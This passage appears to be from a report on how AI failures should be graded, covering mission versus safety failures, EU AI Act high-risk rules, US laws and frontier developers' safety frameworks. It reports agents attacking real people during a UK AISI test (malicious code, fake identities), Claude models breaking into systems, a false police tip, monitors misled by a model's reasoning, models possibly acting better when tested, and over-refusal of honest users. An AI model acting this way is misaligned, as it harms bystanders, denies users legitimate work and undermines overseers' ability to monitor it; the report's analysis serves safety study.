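The model technically succeeded at its assignment. It invented a task that suited the page and completed it, so a count of finished tasks would have included this one. Someone working only to make the model better at its assignment would have had no reason to change anything. But a false lead can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person.

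It did neither, because the website's spam filter caught the tip before detectives saw it (Police1, *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the case with other unwanted actions that had "minimal real-world impact", and rates them well below the company's earlier cybersecurity incidents. That fairly describes what happened, but safety engineers grade a hazard by what it could credibly lead to, and the only protection that worked here was a filter meant for spam.

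### The July 2026 test at the AI Security Institute

A more serious case began as a routine test of hacking ability. UK AISI asked agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. To see the most the models could do, it switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks and left the agents connected to the internet. It ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*.

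Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five. The other two occurred in one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, though it said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

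Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. UK AISI concluded that it acted as it did to complete its task, and listed its persistence among the causes. People normally want agents to be persistent, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is unreliable. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task seem to have no permitted solution. The prompt cannot be the whole explanation, since the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

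Better information alone would probably not have prevented the incident. It could be defended as a mistake about facts if the agent took the real project for part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using simulated copies of the exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models.

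Anthropic had already changed its mind on the same question. It had disclosed four other incidents, three in July 2026 and one in September, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, again during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July the company called the first three incidents closer to operational failures. In September, after a longer investigation, it withdrew that account, which had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It instead blamed biased reasoning and "recklessness", a willingness to continue a task even when this could do harm.

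The investigators still found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task. In one of the four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other people's systems after it was unable to abort its task. A train can be fail-safe because it has brakes, and an agent needs an equivalent, such as a way to hand back a task unfinished. The people who design the task have to provide it.

Anthropic then measured how often its models behave like this in a hacking exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The exercise distinguishes reliability from safety unusually clearly, because an agent has to fail the task to be safe.

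Anthropic's newer models did better in these tests, but the reason is disputed. Brinsa reports that when Anthropic replayed the AISI incident, its newer models began the attack between zero and 13% of the time, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. Anthropic doubts that the newer models did better because they recognised a test. AISI is less sure, because the newer models mention being tested far more often. If recognition explains part of the difference, the models could do worse in real work than in the replays.

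The same investigation found a weakness in one of the protective layers. Anthropic had tried monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event and look for sabotage or recklessness. These would have missed the worst of the earlier incidents, in which Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as unreal. When a monitor depends on the agent's own account, one fault can make both the agent and the monitor fail. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

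### Harmful goals

In all of these incidents, the people who set the task meant no harm, but other people use AI to cause harm deliberately. Anthropic (2026) found that AI carried out or coordinated the attack, rather than only answering questions, in most of the cyber operations covered by its September 2026 threat intelligence report. The attackers ranged from state services to individuals working alone.

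An agent that serves such a user well is reliable in Leveson's sense. Simple arithmetic shows why this reverses the usual value of reliability. If people give an agent n tasks, it succeeds with probability p, and each failure costs the owner L, the expected loss from failed missions is

n(1 − p)L

If m of its users are attackers who each make one attempt, and each successful attack does damage D, the expected damage is

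mpD

Suppose developers raise p, the probability that the system completes a task, from 0.2 to 0.8 for every kind of task. Losses from failed missions fall to a quarter, and damage from attacks quadruples. The damage could grow even more, because a tool that works four times out of five will attract attackers who would not have bothered with one that usually fails. In practice p differs from task to task, and safeguards are meant to keep it high for honest users and low for attackers.

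Refusing a harmful request is the main way an agent can do that, but it can also refuse honest requests by mistake. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and an agent refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the honest ones. Out of a million requests, it will stop 990 attacks and turn away 9,990 honest users, about ten for every attack. That may be acceptable if the attacks are serious enough. Still, each of those honest users has had a mission failure, much like the laboratory whose coding assistant would not do safety research.

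Frontier developers deal with misuse mostly through thresholds for dangerous abilities, which are separate from whether a customer's project succeeds. The separation makes sense because no mission grade could cover both misuse and project success. A ransomware gang's operation is also a goal-directed activity, and its software is mission-critical to the gang, but assuring that the software works would help the gang harm its victims.

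### Whose goal?

Widening the idea of the goal could keep "goal-directed failure" as a single category. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines a model's alignment as whether it "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". By that definition, an agent that attacks a bystander has failed, even if it completes its task. The definition also covers gaming, since a timer is intended to measure something, and the case of Lemkin's database, since the agent ignored a limit he had set.

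This definition works less well when nobody has stated the limit. The list of prohibitions for Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't mention forms, and AISI's instructions didn't mention strangers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thinks that stating the scope more clearly might have prevented some of its incidents, but grants that Claude meets ambiguous tasks every day. No list will cover everything an agent could do on the open internet. One fix is to include limits that any sensible person would take for granted, but then people have to agree on them, and they may do so only after something has gone wrong.

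It also doesn't cover an attacker, who intends the result. It would if "intended" meant intended by the developer, but the developer's wishes are a strange standard for an ambulance service's mission. So the four outcomes don't form one category. A missed goal and a gamed goal are both mission failures, though only the missed goal is easy to see. Harm caused while pursuing a goal is a safety failure, and it can happen even when the mission succeeds. If the goal is harmful, the danger comes from the mission succeeding.

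The goal in the prompt is too narrow a basis for the mission grade. In the July test, the agent's task was to find the data, but AISI was running the test to measure what the models could do. When AISI discovered the attack, it stopped all related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. The run was therefore a failure for AISI, even though the agent pursued its assigned task throughout. Similarly, an ambulance service exists to get help to patients, and a low average response time in its records is useful only as a sign that it does.

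A mission grade should therefore refer to the activity of the organisation that deploys the agent, as in Sommerville's definition. Before deployment, the organisation can write down what the activity is for and what would count as its failure. It can then judge a gamed result as a failure even when the agent has met every stated target. A customer or employee who uses the agent may have other goals, and their failures may not count as failures for the organisation, which is a reason to check whether anyone besides the organisation could suffer losses.

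Physical harm needs a grade that doesn't depend on anyone's goal. AISI could repair its evaluation and run it again, so the loss to its mission was modest. But if the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, anyone who installed the software could have been exposed, including people with no stake in the test. How badly they might have been hurt depends on what they used the software for, which can't be inferred from the agent's task or AISI's purpose.

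## Where do AI laws draw the line?

The European Union's AI Act puts its longest list of requirements on AI systems that could injure people or violate their rights. It has no separate grade for a system whose failure would only prevent its owner from completing a task, which makes it more like the scales for cars and aircraft than those for spacecraft. In the United States, a federal memorandum puts danger to people and the loss of valuable property under one label, while a Californian law sets one threshold in deaths and injuries and another in dollars.

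The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), it regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as most uses that infer employees' emotions at work. It requires some other systems to make clear that people are dealing with AI, and it leaves most of the rest unregulated.

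High-risk systems are legal but must meet many conditions. Their providers, usually the companies that develop them, must manage risks, use suitable training data, document the design, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is accurate, robust and secure. The accuracy requirement also provides some assurance that a dangerous system does its job.

The "high-risk" category has no levels, unlike safety integrity, which has four. A lift's door controller and a lie detector for asylum seekers can both be high-risk, and both must then meet the same basic requirements. A system's obligations therefore depend almost entirely on whether it is classed as high-risk.

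### Two routes to high-risk status

The first way an AI system can be classed as high-risk is through product safety law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on the safety of products such as lifts, toys, pressure equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. AI in this group is high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it before sale. This assessment requirement makes the AI Act rely on older judgements about which products are dangerous. Some product laws let a manufacturer follow official standards and do the check itself, but choosing that option doesn't remove the high-risk label.

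Cars and aircraft are also in Annex I, but most of the Act's requirements apply to them only through their own industries' rules, such as those EASA is writing for aviation. The July 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same group.

The second route is Annex III, which lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses named under each area count. Dispatching ambulances is one of them, so an agent that ranks emergency calls is high-risk whether or not it is a safety component. The same model would not be high-risk if it drafted the ambulance service's monthly report. The Act therefore classifies uses rather than models, although a provider determines the use by stating what its system is for.

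The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explain both routes with dozens of examples. They differ from safety engineering practice on two points.

Under ISO 26262, a hazard gets a lower level if a driver can control it, but under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't by itself move a listed use out of the high-risk group. A provider can claim an exemption by showing that its system does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting application files before an admissions officer reads them, though systems that profile people don't qualify. A dispatcher who approves each of the agent's decisions would therefore help the ambulance service meet the Act's requirements, but would not exempt it from them.

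ISO 26262 also lets engineers split a demanding requirement between independent parts, so that a simple monitor can meet most of it. The European Commission instead treats several AI systems, including groups of agents, as one system if their joint output influences a decision in a high-risk use. This rule stops a provider from dividing a dangerous decision among agents that each look harmless. It also rewards good design less, because a well-isolated planning agent may have to meet the same requirements as the monitor that guards against its mistakes.

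### The two tests for a safety component

Under Article 3(14) of the Act, a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The safety-function test depends on what the provider meant the component to do, and the main evidence is in the instructions and sales material. The failure test depends on what could go wrong, so the evidence comes from the system's design and an analysis of how it fails.

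The Commission's examples show why the Act needs both:

| AI system | Provider's purpose | Possible result of a failure | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that stops a robot when someone enters its cell | Prevent injury | The robot hits someone | Yes, under either test |
| Controller for a lift's doors | Run the lift efficiently | The doors injure a passenger | Yes, under the failure test |
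| Targeting for a crop sprayer | Use less chemical | The machine sprays a person nearby | Yes, under the failure test |
| Music recommendations in a toy | Entertain | The toy plays a song the child dislikes | No |

Whether an AI system counts as a safety component can depend on the design of the product it controls. In a household gas appliance, AI that adjusts the burner to save gas is a safety component if a fault could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion, even though saving gas isn't a safety function. AI that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would only leave the house cold or raise the bill. The burner AI would stop being a safety component if an engineer added a separate device that cuts off the gas whenever combustion becomes dangerous, provided the AI's failure could then no longer endanger anyone.

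The failure test covers software that its owner thinks of as mission software. It is close to Sommerville's definition of safety-critical but has a weakness that matters more for agents. The test refers to "failure or malfunctioning", and an agent that reaches its goal by harming someone may have neither failed nor malfunctioned. The Commission counts wrong outputs, loss of function, gradual drift, delays and misclassification as failures. A regulator could argue that any dangerous action is a wrong output. A provider could answer that its agent did what the customer asked, as the Mars Polar Lander's software followed its requirements.

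The draft also does not count damage to reputation, "purely financial loss", minor drops in service or inconvenience as danger unless they involve a safety hazard. It does count loss of or damage to property. A fire that destroys a €10,000 machine is therefore the kind of harm this test covers, while Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million is not, because it involved no physical damage. The EU handles the continuity of financial services separately, under DORA.

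### What the July 2026 amendment changed

Legislators thought the old definition was too unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation 2026/1744, rewrote it and added new paragraphs to Article 6. The regulation entered into force on 27 July.

Under the definition, a component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property. Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), however, such a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Article 6(1c) excludes products that need an outside check only for reasons other than health and safety, such as possible radio interference.

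These paragraphs put into law much of what the Commission had written in its draft two months earlier. The gas burner controller would still be a safety component, and the heating scheduler would not. But the amendment also made the treatment of property unclear, because Article 3(14) mentions property twice while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety.

Suppose an AI system tunes an unattended turbine to use less fuel, and the worst it could do is wreck the turbine in an empty building. The system looks like a safety component under Article 3(14), because its failure endangers property. Article 6(1a) seems to exclude it as a system for improving performance, and Article 6(1b) doesn't reverse the exclusion, because nobody would be hurt. On that reading, the EU has moved from a definition of harm like IEC 61508's to one closer to the carmakers' injury-only scale.

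Under another reading, the turbine controller would still be covered. A system that can destroy a machine might not count as being used "solely" for non-safety purposes, so the exclusion might never apply to it. The amendment's explanatory text slightly supports this reading, since it still refers to risks to persons or property. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively.

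### Critical infrastructure and Recital 55

For critical infrastructure, the Act's stated reasons are broader than its rule. Annex III covers safety components in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to Recital 55, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the Act, these systems are covered because their failure could endanger lives and health on a large scale and cause "appreciable disruptions in the ordinary conduct of social and economic activities".

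The second half of that reason is about mission failure, and it describes the Iberian blackout well. But a system whose failure would cause disruption is high-risk only if it is also a safety component. Recital 55 describes these components as ones the infrastructure does not need to function. One of the Commission's examples is AI that spots overweight vehicles on weak bridges. The bridges can operate without this AI, which the Commission compares to an emergency button. Taken literally, the recital nearly reverses the idea of mission-critical, because a system the grid could not run without would not belong in this part of the list.

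The draft guidelines make the rule narrower again. They concentrate on whether the AI directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and so prevents injury or physical damage. The Commission sorts its examples from the electricity supply like this:

| AI system in an electricity grid | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on critical functions such as load, stability or shutdown | Yes |
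| Forecasts demand to optimise the grid | No |
| Warns the control centre of a coming outage | No |
| Detects anomalies so that an operator can check them | No |
| Forecasts imbalances over periods such as 15 minutes, where an error could affect the grid's stability | No |

The contrast between anomaly detection and demand forecasting looks sensible. Other systems protect the grid if a forecast is wrong, while a missed anomaly could leave an operator unaware that a shutdown is needed. The other rows make the contrast less clear, because two of them also involve anomaly detection and one of those is excluded because an operator checks the results. Elsewhere in the same guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a use is listed.

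The outage warning is the weakest of these exclusions. The Commission reasons that the warning is only one of several precautions and that a false alarm would not cause an outage. But it does not consider missed warnings. Operators who have come to rely on the system may not switch loads in time if it fails to warn them. A designer of a rocket's self-destruct system would consider both kinds of error.

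The treatment of indirect harm is also uneven. AI that controls traffic lights is high-risk, partly because a malfunction could cause gridlock and block an ambulance. The imbalance forecast is not high-risk, because its link to any harm is not direct, although a power cut can also stop people from getting help. Article 6(1b), adopted after the draft came out, doesn't use the word "direct", so a grid operator could reasonably ask whether its forecasting system now counts as high-risk if an error could contribute to a blackout that endangers people on breathing equipment.

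Telephone networks raise the same problem. The draft classes a fire alarm controller in a data centre as high-risk, but not AI that optimises a network or predicts its load. An agent that carried out firewall upgrades, like the upgrade that cut off emergency calls at Optus, would probably fall outside the draft's high-risk examples because its job is to keep the network running, not to protect people. A regulator would still have a good argument under Article 6(1b) for classing it as high-risk.

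Several further limits apply to infrastructure:

- **The operator.** The draft counts a system only if an EU country has formally identified its operator as a critical entity. The same pressure monitor could be high-risk at one water company and not at a smaller one nearby.
- **Backups.** Anyone classifying a system should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. This comes closest to the engineers' practice of giving credit for an independent protective function.
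- **Cybersecurity.** AI used solely to detect or stop attackers doesn't count, even if an attack could shut off the electricity. In ordinary products, by contrast, a cybersecurity component can qualify if its failure would endanger people or property.

The EU AI Act recognises disruption as a harm once something has gone wrong. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, which include serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone is hurt. But if a forecasting tool not classed as high-risk helped to cause a blackout, its provider would not have the same duty to report it.

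### The proposal to include continuity

Between June and July 2025, the European Commission consulted the public on the EU's high-risk AI rules and received 547 responses. About a fifth of the respondents suggested additions to Annex III or raised the possibility of new areas. Several wanted the annex's section on critical infrastructure to extend beyond safety components to systems integral to "reliability and continuity".

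The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (COM(2026) 234) did not adopt the idea. The Commission decided to monitor how widely companies use such systems and what harm results. Many EU governments also saw no need to change the list yet, since the high-risk rules had not started to apply.

Waiting is defensible, because a list that covered everything important to a power company could include its billing software. The Commission can also add a use to an existing area without new legislation only if the use poses at least as much risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as those already listed. Interrupted service is not one of those risks, so supporters of an addition would have to show that interruptions endanger people, which would be easier for emergency calls than for card payments.

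The Commission's search for evidence was not well suited to finding such cases. The Commission examined 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025, mainly from a database built on news coverage. It excluded almost half because they fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and it also excluded hypothetical incidents. It studied about 30% more closely, and roughly a third of those concerned the areas in Annex III, most commonly policing, borders, education, essential services and justice.

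Infrastructure failures are rare, and journalists may not learn that AI contributed to one. A safety engineer would not conclude from the small number of reported accidents that the hazard is minor. Seventeen months of news reports could not show whether a system came close to the failure rates that SIL 4 allows. Monitoring will be more useful if it includes near misses and analyses of what could happen.

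### Harm to people's rights

Most of Annex III covers harms that are neither physical injuries nor failed tasks. Suppose an agent shortlists job applicants and quietly rejects everyone over 50. No one is physically injured, and the employer may still fill every post on time with good staff. But the rejected applicants have been denied equal treatment, which the law protects. Annex III lists AI for selecting job applicants for this reason, along with systems that decide who gets into a school or receives public benefits.

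Credit scoring shows that this protection is different from protection against financial loss. AI that scores people's creditworthiness is on the list because being refused credit can affect their access to essential services. The draft guidelines leave out AI that scores only companies, even though being refused a loan could bankrupt a firm and put its employees out of work. The bank's own losses from a bad scoring model don't count either.

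Adding a mission grade to a safety grade would therefore not reproduce the line EU law draws. An organisation using only those two scales could give the hiring agent a low grade on both. It would need a third scale for unfair treatment, or a separate legal check. The third scale would also need different evidence from a safety scale, such as a comparison of rejection rates between groups.

### General-purpose models follow a separate track

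The high-risk rules depend on a system's purpose, so they suit a lift controller better than a model that people can use for almost anything. The Act therefore sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. The most capable of these models may pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that can spread through the products and services built on them. Their providers must assess and reduce this risk in the model itself, before anyone knows all the ways customers will use it.

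Providers can follow a code of practice that asks them to write a safety framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers one of the code's commitments, which borrows from older industries. Under it, companies assign four responsibilities internally: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The report compares these with good practice in safety-critical industries. The division resembles the aviation rule that someone other than the author must check important work, but it applies to how a company is organised, not to each piece of evidence.

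The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. A provider that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers, but following the code doesn't create that presumption. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

An ambulance dispatch agent built on a frontier model can come under both sets of rules. The developer has duties for the model, and the provider of the dispatch system has duties for that use. If one company supplies both the model and the system, the EU's AI Office supervises the system. If that company instead supplied a safety component for an electricity grid, national authorities would supervise it, because the July amendment leaves critical infrastructure to them. The regulators most likely to understand the model may therefore not be the ones who check its use in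 a grid.

### Draft guidelines and later deadlines

Companies must classify their AI systems before the EU has finalized its guidelines on how to do so. The European Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026. A week later the guidelines were still a draft, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), although the Commission had by then adopted final guidelines on transparency. The final version is due by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article by the compliance software company Secure Privacy. It will not be binding, but regulators will probably start from it.

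The July amendment also postponed the high-risk requirements:

| Systems | New starting date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency dispatch | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The requirements for Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026 but were delayed, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the harmonised standards, on how providers manage quality. The rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's briefing.

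For systems already in use on the starting date, the high-risk requirements generally apply only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A public ambulance service that introduced a dispatch agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the requirements applied. In practice the period might be shorter, because developers often replace frontier models, and a new model inside the agent could well be a significant change.

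### American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's high-risk list. The closest federal category, "high-impact" AI, applies only to the government's own use of AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defined it in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect certain interests, including civil rights, access to services such as housing and credit, human health and safety, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets such as high-value property.

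The "high-impact" label covers injury, unfair treatment and some mission failures. A NASA system that steered an uncrewed probe could be high-impact because of the probe's value, even though nobody would be in danger. The memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide a way to appeal. An appeal can help someone who has lost a benefit, but it is little use when a probe is lost. Because the label doesn't show which interest is at stake, an agency has to work that out again when deciding what each requirement should involve.

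California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per casualty, which is in the same range as the US military's table, where one death is in the same row as losses of $10 million or more.

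SB 53 covers a large loss only if the model caused it in one of three ways, so it excludes an ordinary mistake in routine work, however many people die. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human supervision in a cyberattack or in conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

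New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

Three hypothetical failures show how far apart these lines are:

| Failure | EU high-risk rules | OMB memorandum | SB 53 |
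|---|---|---|---|
| A dispatch agent sends ambulances to the wrong streets, and 60 patients die | Covers the agent | Covers the agent if a federal agency uses it | Does not treat this as a catastrophic risk |
| An unsupervised agent launches a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property and injures nobody | Depend on the agent's intended use; the rules for general-purpose models may also apply | Depends on what a federal agency was using the agent for | Treats this as a catastrophic risk |
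| Navigation software loses an uncrewed probe worth $125 million | Do not cover the software | May cover the software if a federal agency uses it | Does not treat this as a catastrophic risk |

SB 53 groups deaths and financial losses together, but its threshold is so high that few deployments would reach it. It was written for rare disasters involving the most capable models, so it is a poor guide to how carefully an ambulance service should check its software. The EU's threshold is far lower, and a danger to one lift passenger can meet it.

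The newest American commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the title doesn't limit the accord to the most advanced systems. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Both commitments apply to the companies regardless of how customers use their models. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

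## What do frontier developers grade?

Frontier developers mostly grade what a model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ask, for instance, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A model can get a high grade for an ability that none of its customers use, and putting it in charge of ambulances does not raise the grade. Under engineering standards, the grade depends on what a function's failure would cause. An engineer using ISO 26262 asks what a fault in a car's emergency braking could do to people on the road.

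Each company sets out its grades in a safety framework, which lists the abilities it tests for and the precautions it will add when a model has them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, these company policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### Three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework cover similar risks:

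| Framework | Risk areas | One threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known kind of weapon | Filters on dangerous requests, controls on who is exempt from them, searches for ways around them, tighter security |
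| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant | Tighter security |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Misuse; machine-learning research; misalignment | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | A safety case, including for large-scale use inside the company |

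Anthropic's other weapons threshold concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. Because these definitions change quickly, a statement that a model has crossed a threshold means little without the policy's version number. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists revised thresholds for both novel weapons and automated AI research.

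Crossing a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. GovAI explains that under the original policy, the company promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. The third version, announced in February (Anthropic, 2026), separates what the company plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations alone, because if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Aircraft software companies face this problem less because EASA applies the same rules to their competitors.

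OpenAI grades each ability as High or Critical. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, a High grade in biology or cybersecurity calls for tighter security and, before release, safeguards against misuse. At the time, OpenAI had not specified how it would respond to a Critical grade. It has since announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, having graded earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Safety engineers would recognise this reasoning, since OpenAI treated its inability to show that the danger was absent as a finding.

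*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its critical levels. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next round of tests will stay below the critical level. The gap between the threshold and the critical level therefore has to be larger than any jump in ability between rounds.

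### Why developers grade ability

Unlike a company that sells boiler controllers, a company that sells access to a general-purpose model learns about many of its product's uses only after release, if at all. Its customers may be using the same model for tax returns, protein design and ambulance dispatch. The company can't analyse the failure of every function the model might perform, so it tests the model's abilities before release, and the results have some bearing on every deployment.

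Theft is another reason, because someone who steals a model's weights (the internal numbers set during training) can remove the developer's safeguards and use the model for anything. How well to guard the weights therefore depends on what the most dangerous user could do with the model, regardless of how paying customers use it. Anthropic's thresholds for weapons and automated research both call for protection against theft.

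The developers also want time to prepare. OpenAI tracks an ability if the risk from it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Such a risk leaves little room to learn from the first accident. These criteria exclude most ordinary failures. For example, dispatchers sent ambulances to wrong addresses long before AI existed, so an AI system that did the same would probably not count as a net new risk, even if patients died.

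Developers use severity in these frameworks mainly to decide which risks to include. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Sixty deaths from a dispatch error would not meet that description. Anthropic deals with SB 53's lower threshold of 50 casualties in separate documents, and its usage policy and other work cover lesser harms.

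One of Anthropic's thresholds is closer to how an engineer would grade. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act alone and covertly. Reliance and access describe the deployment, and Anthropic calls its full list of thresholds "capability or usage" thresholds. This one addresses sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It includes systems that developers have inadvertently directed toward sabotage, for example through flawed training. But an honest mistake isn't sabotage, so the threshold seems to leave out ordinary error.

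### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Barrett and colleagues found the same omission in a safety case published by Google DeepMind. In it, the company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a scheming model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the ability to act undetected as well as the most skilled humans can, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

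Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the argument for three months, or roughly four months of work for one person. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety arguments that Rushby developed with Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, a tactic Leveson recommends because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

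The reviewers first had trouble working out what the safety case covered. It did not define "severe harm" or specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. It also left unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had relied on the argument when approving the model or had published it only as research.

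Google DeepMind had also published no criticality analysis, the step in which engineers decide how serious a failure would be and so how much evidence to ask for. The reviewers made their own estimate using the automotive scheme:

| Factor | Reviewers' estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | High | The safety case is about severe harm |
| Exposure | Possibly high | Google might use the model in systems such as Search, Android and Chrome |
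| Controllability | Uncertain | The model might get around human oversight |

They concluded that criticality was probably high. Top scores on all three factors would give ASIL D in a car, the strictest level.

The automotive scheme is an awkward fit for the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which is a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The scheme ignores financial loss, so a billion-dollar loss that hurt nobody would score S0. It would also give one death the same score as a thousand. The reviewers' conclusion still holds because several of the routes to harm they describe could kill people, but the method wouldn't have justified it for purely financial harm.

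Those routes include disruption of Google's services, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological weapons and disruption of the financial system. Some don't require scheming, and the reviewers write, "Mundane unreliability rather than misalignment could cause severe harm." They also describe a slower route, in which staff come to depend on AI and check less carefully themselves, so a later model meets less resistance.

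The reviewers cite Knight Capital and CrowdStrike to challenge the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In both cases, ordinary controls let one faulty change through. CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital lost less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and nobody died. Both cases were accidents, whereas Google DeepMind was asking what a model would need to cause harm on purpose. But if a company's checks can miss a disastrous change that nobody tried to hide, they may also miss one that was hidden without much skill.

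When Google DeepMind made its argument, its framework covered misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. It did not cover mistakes, which the company had named as a separate category of risk in other work. A team could therefore complete every assessment in the framework without asking what would happen if the model were wrong. The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case was meant to cover mistakes.

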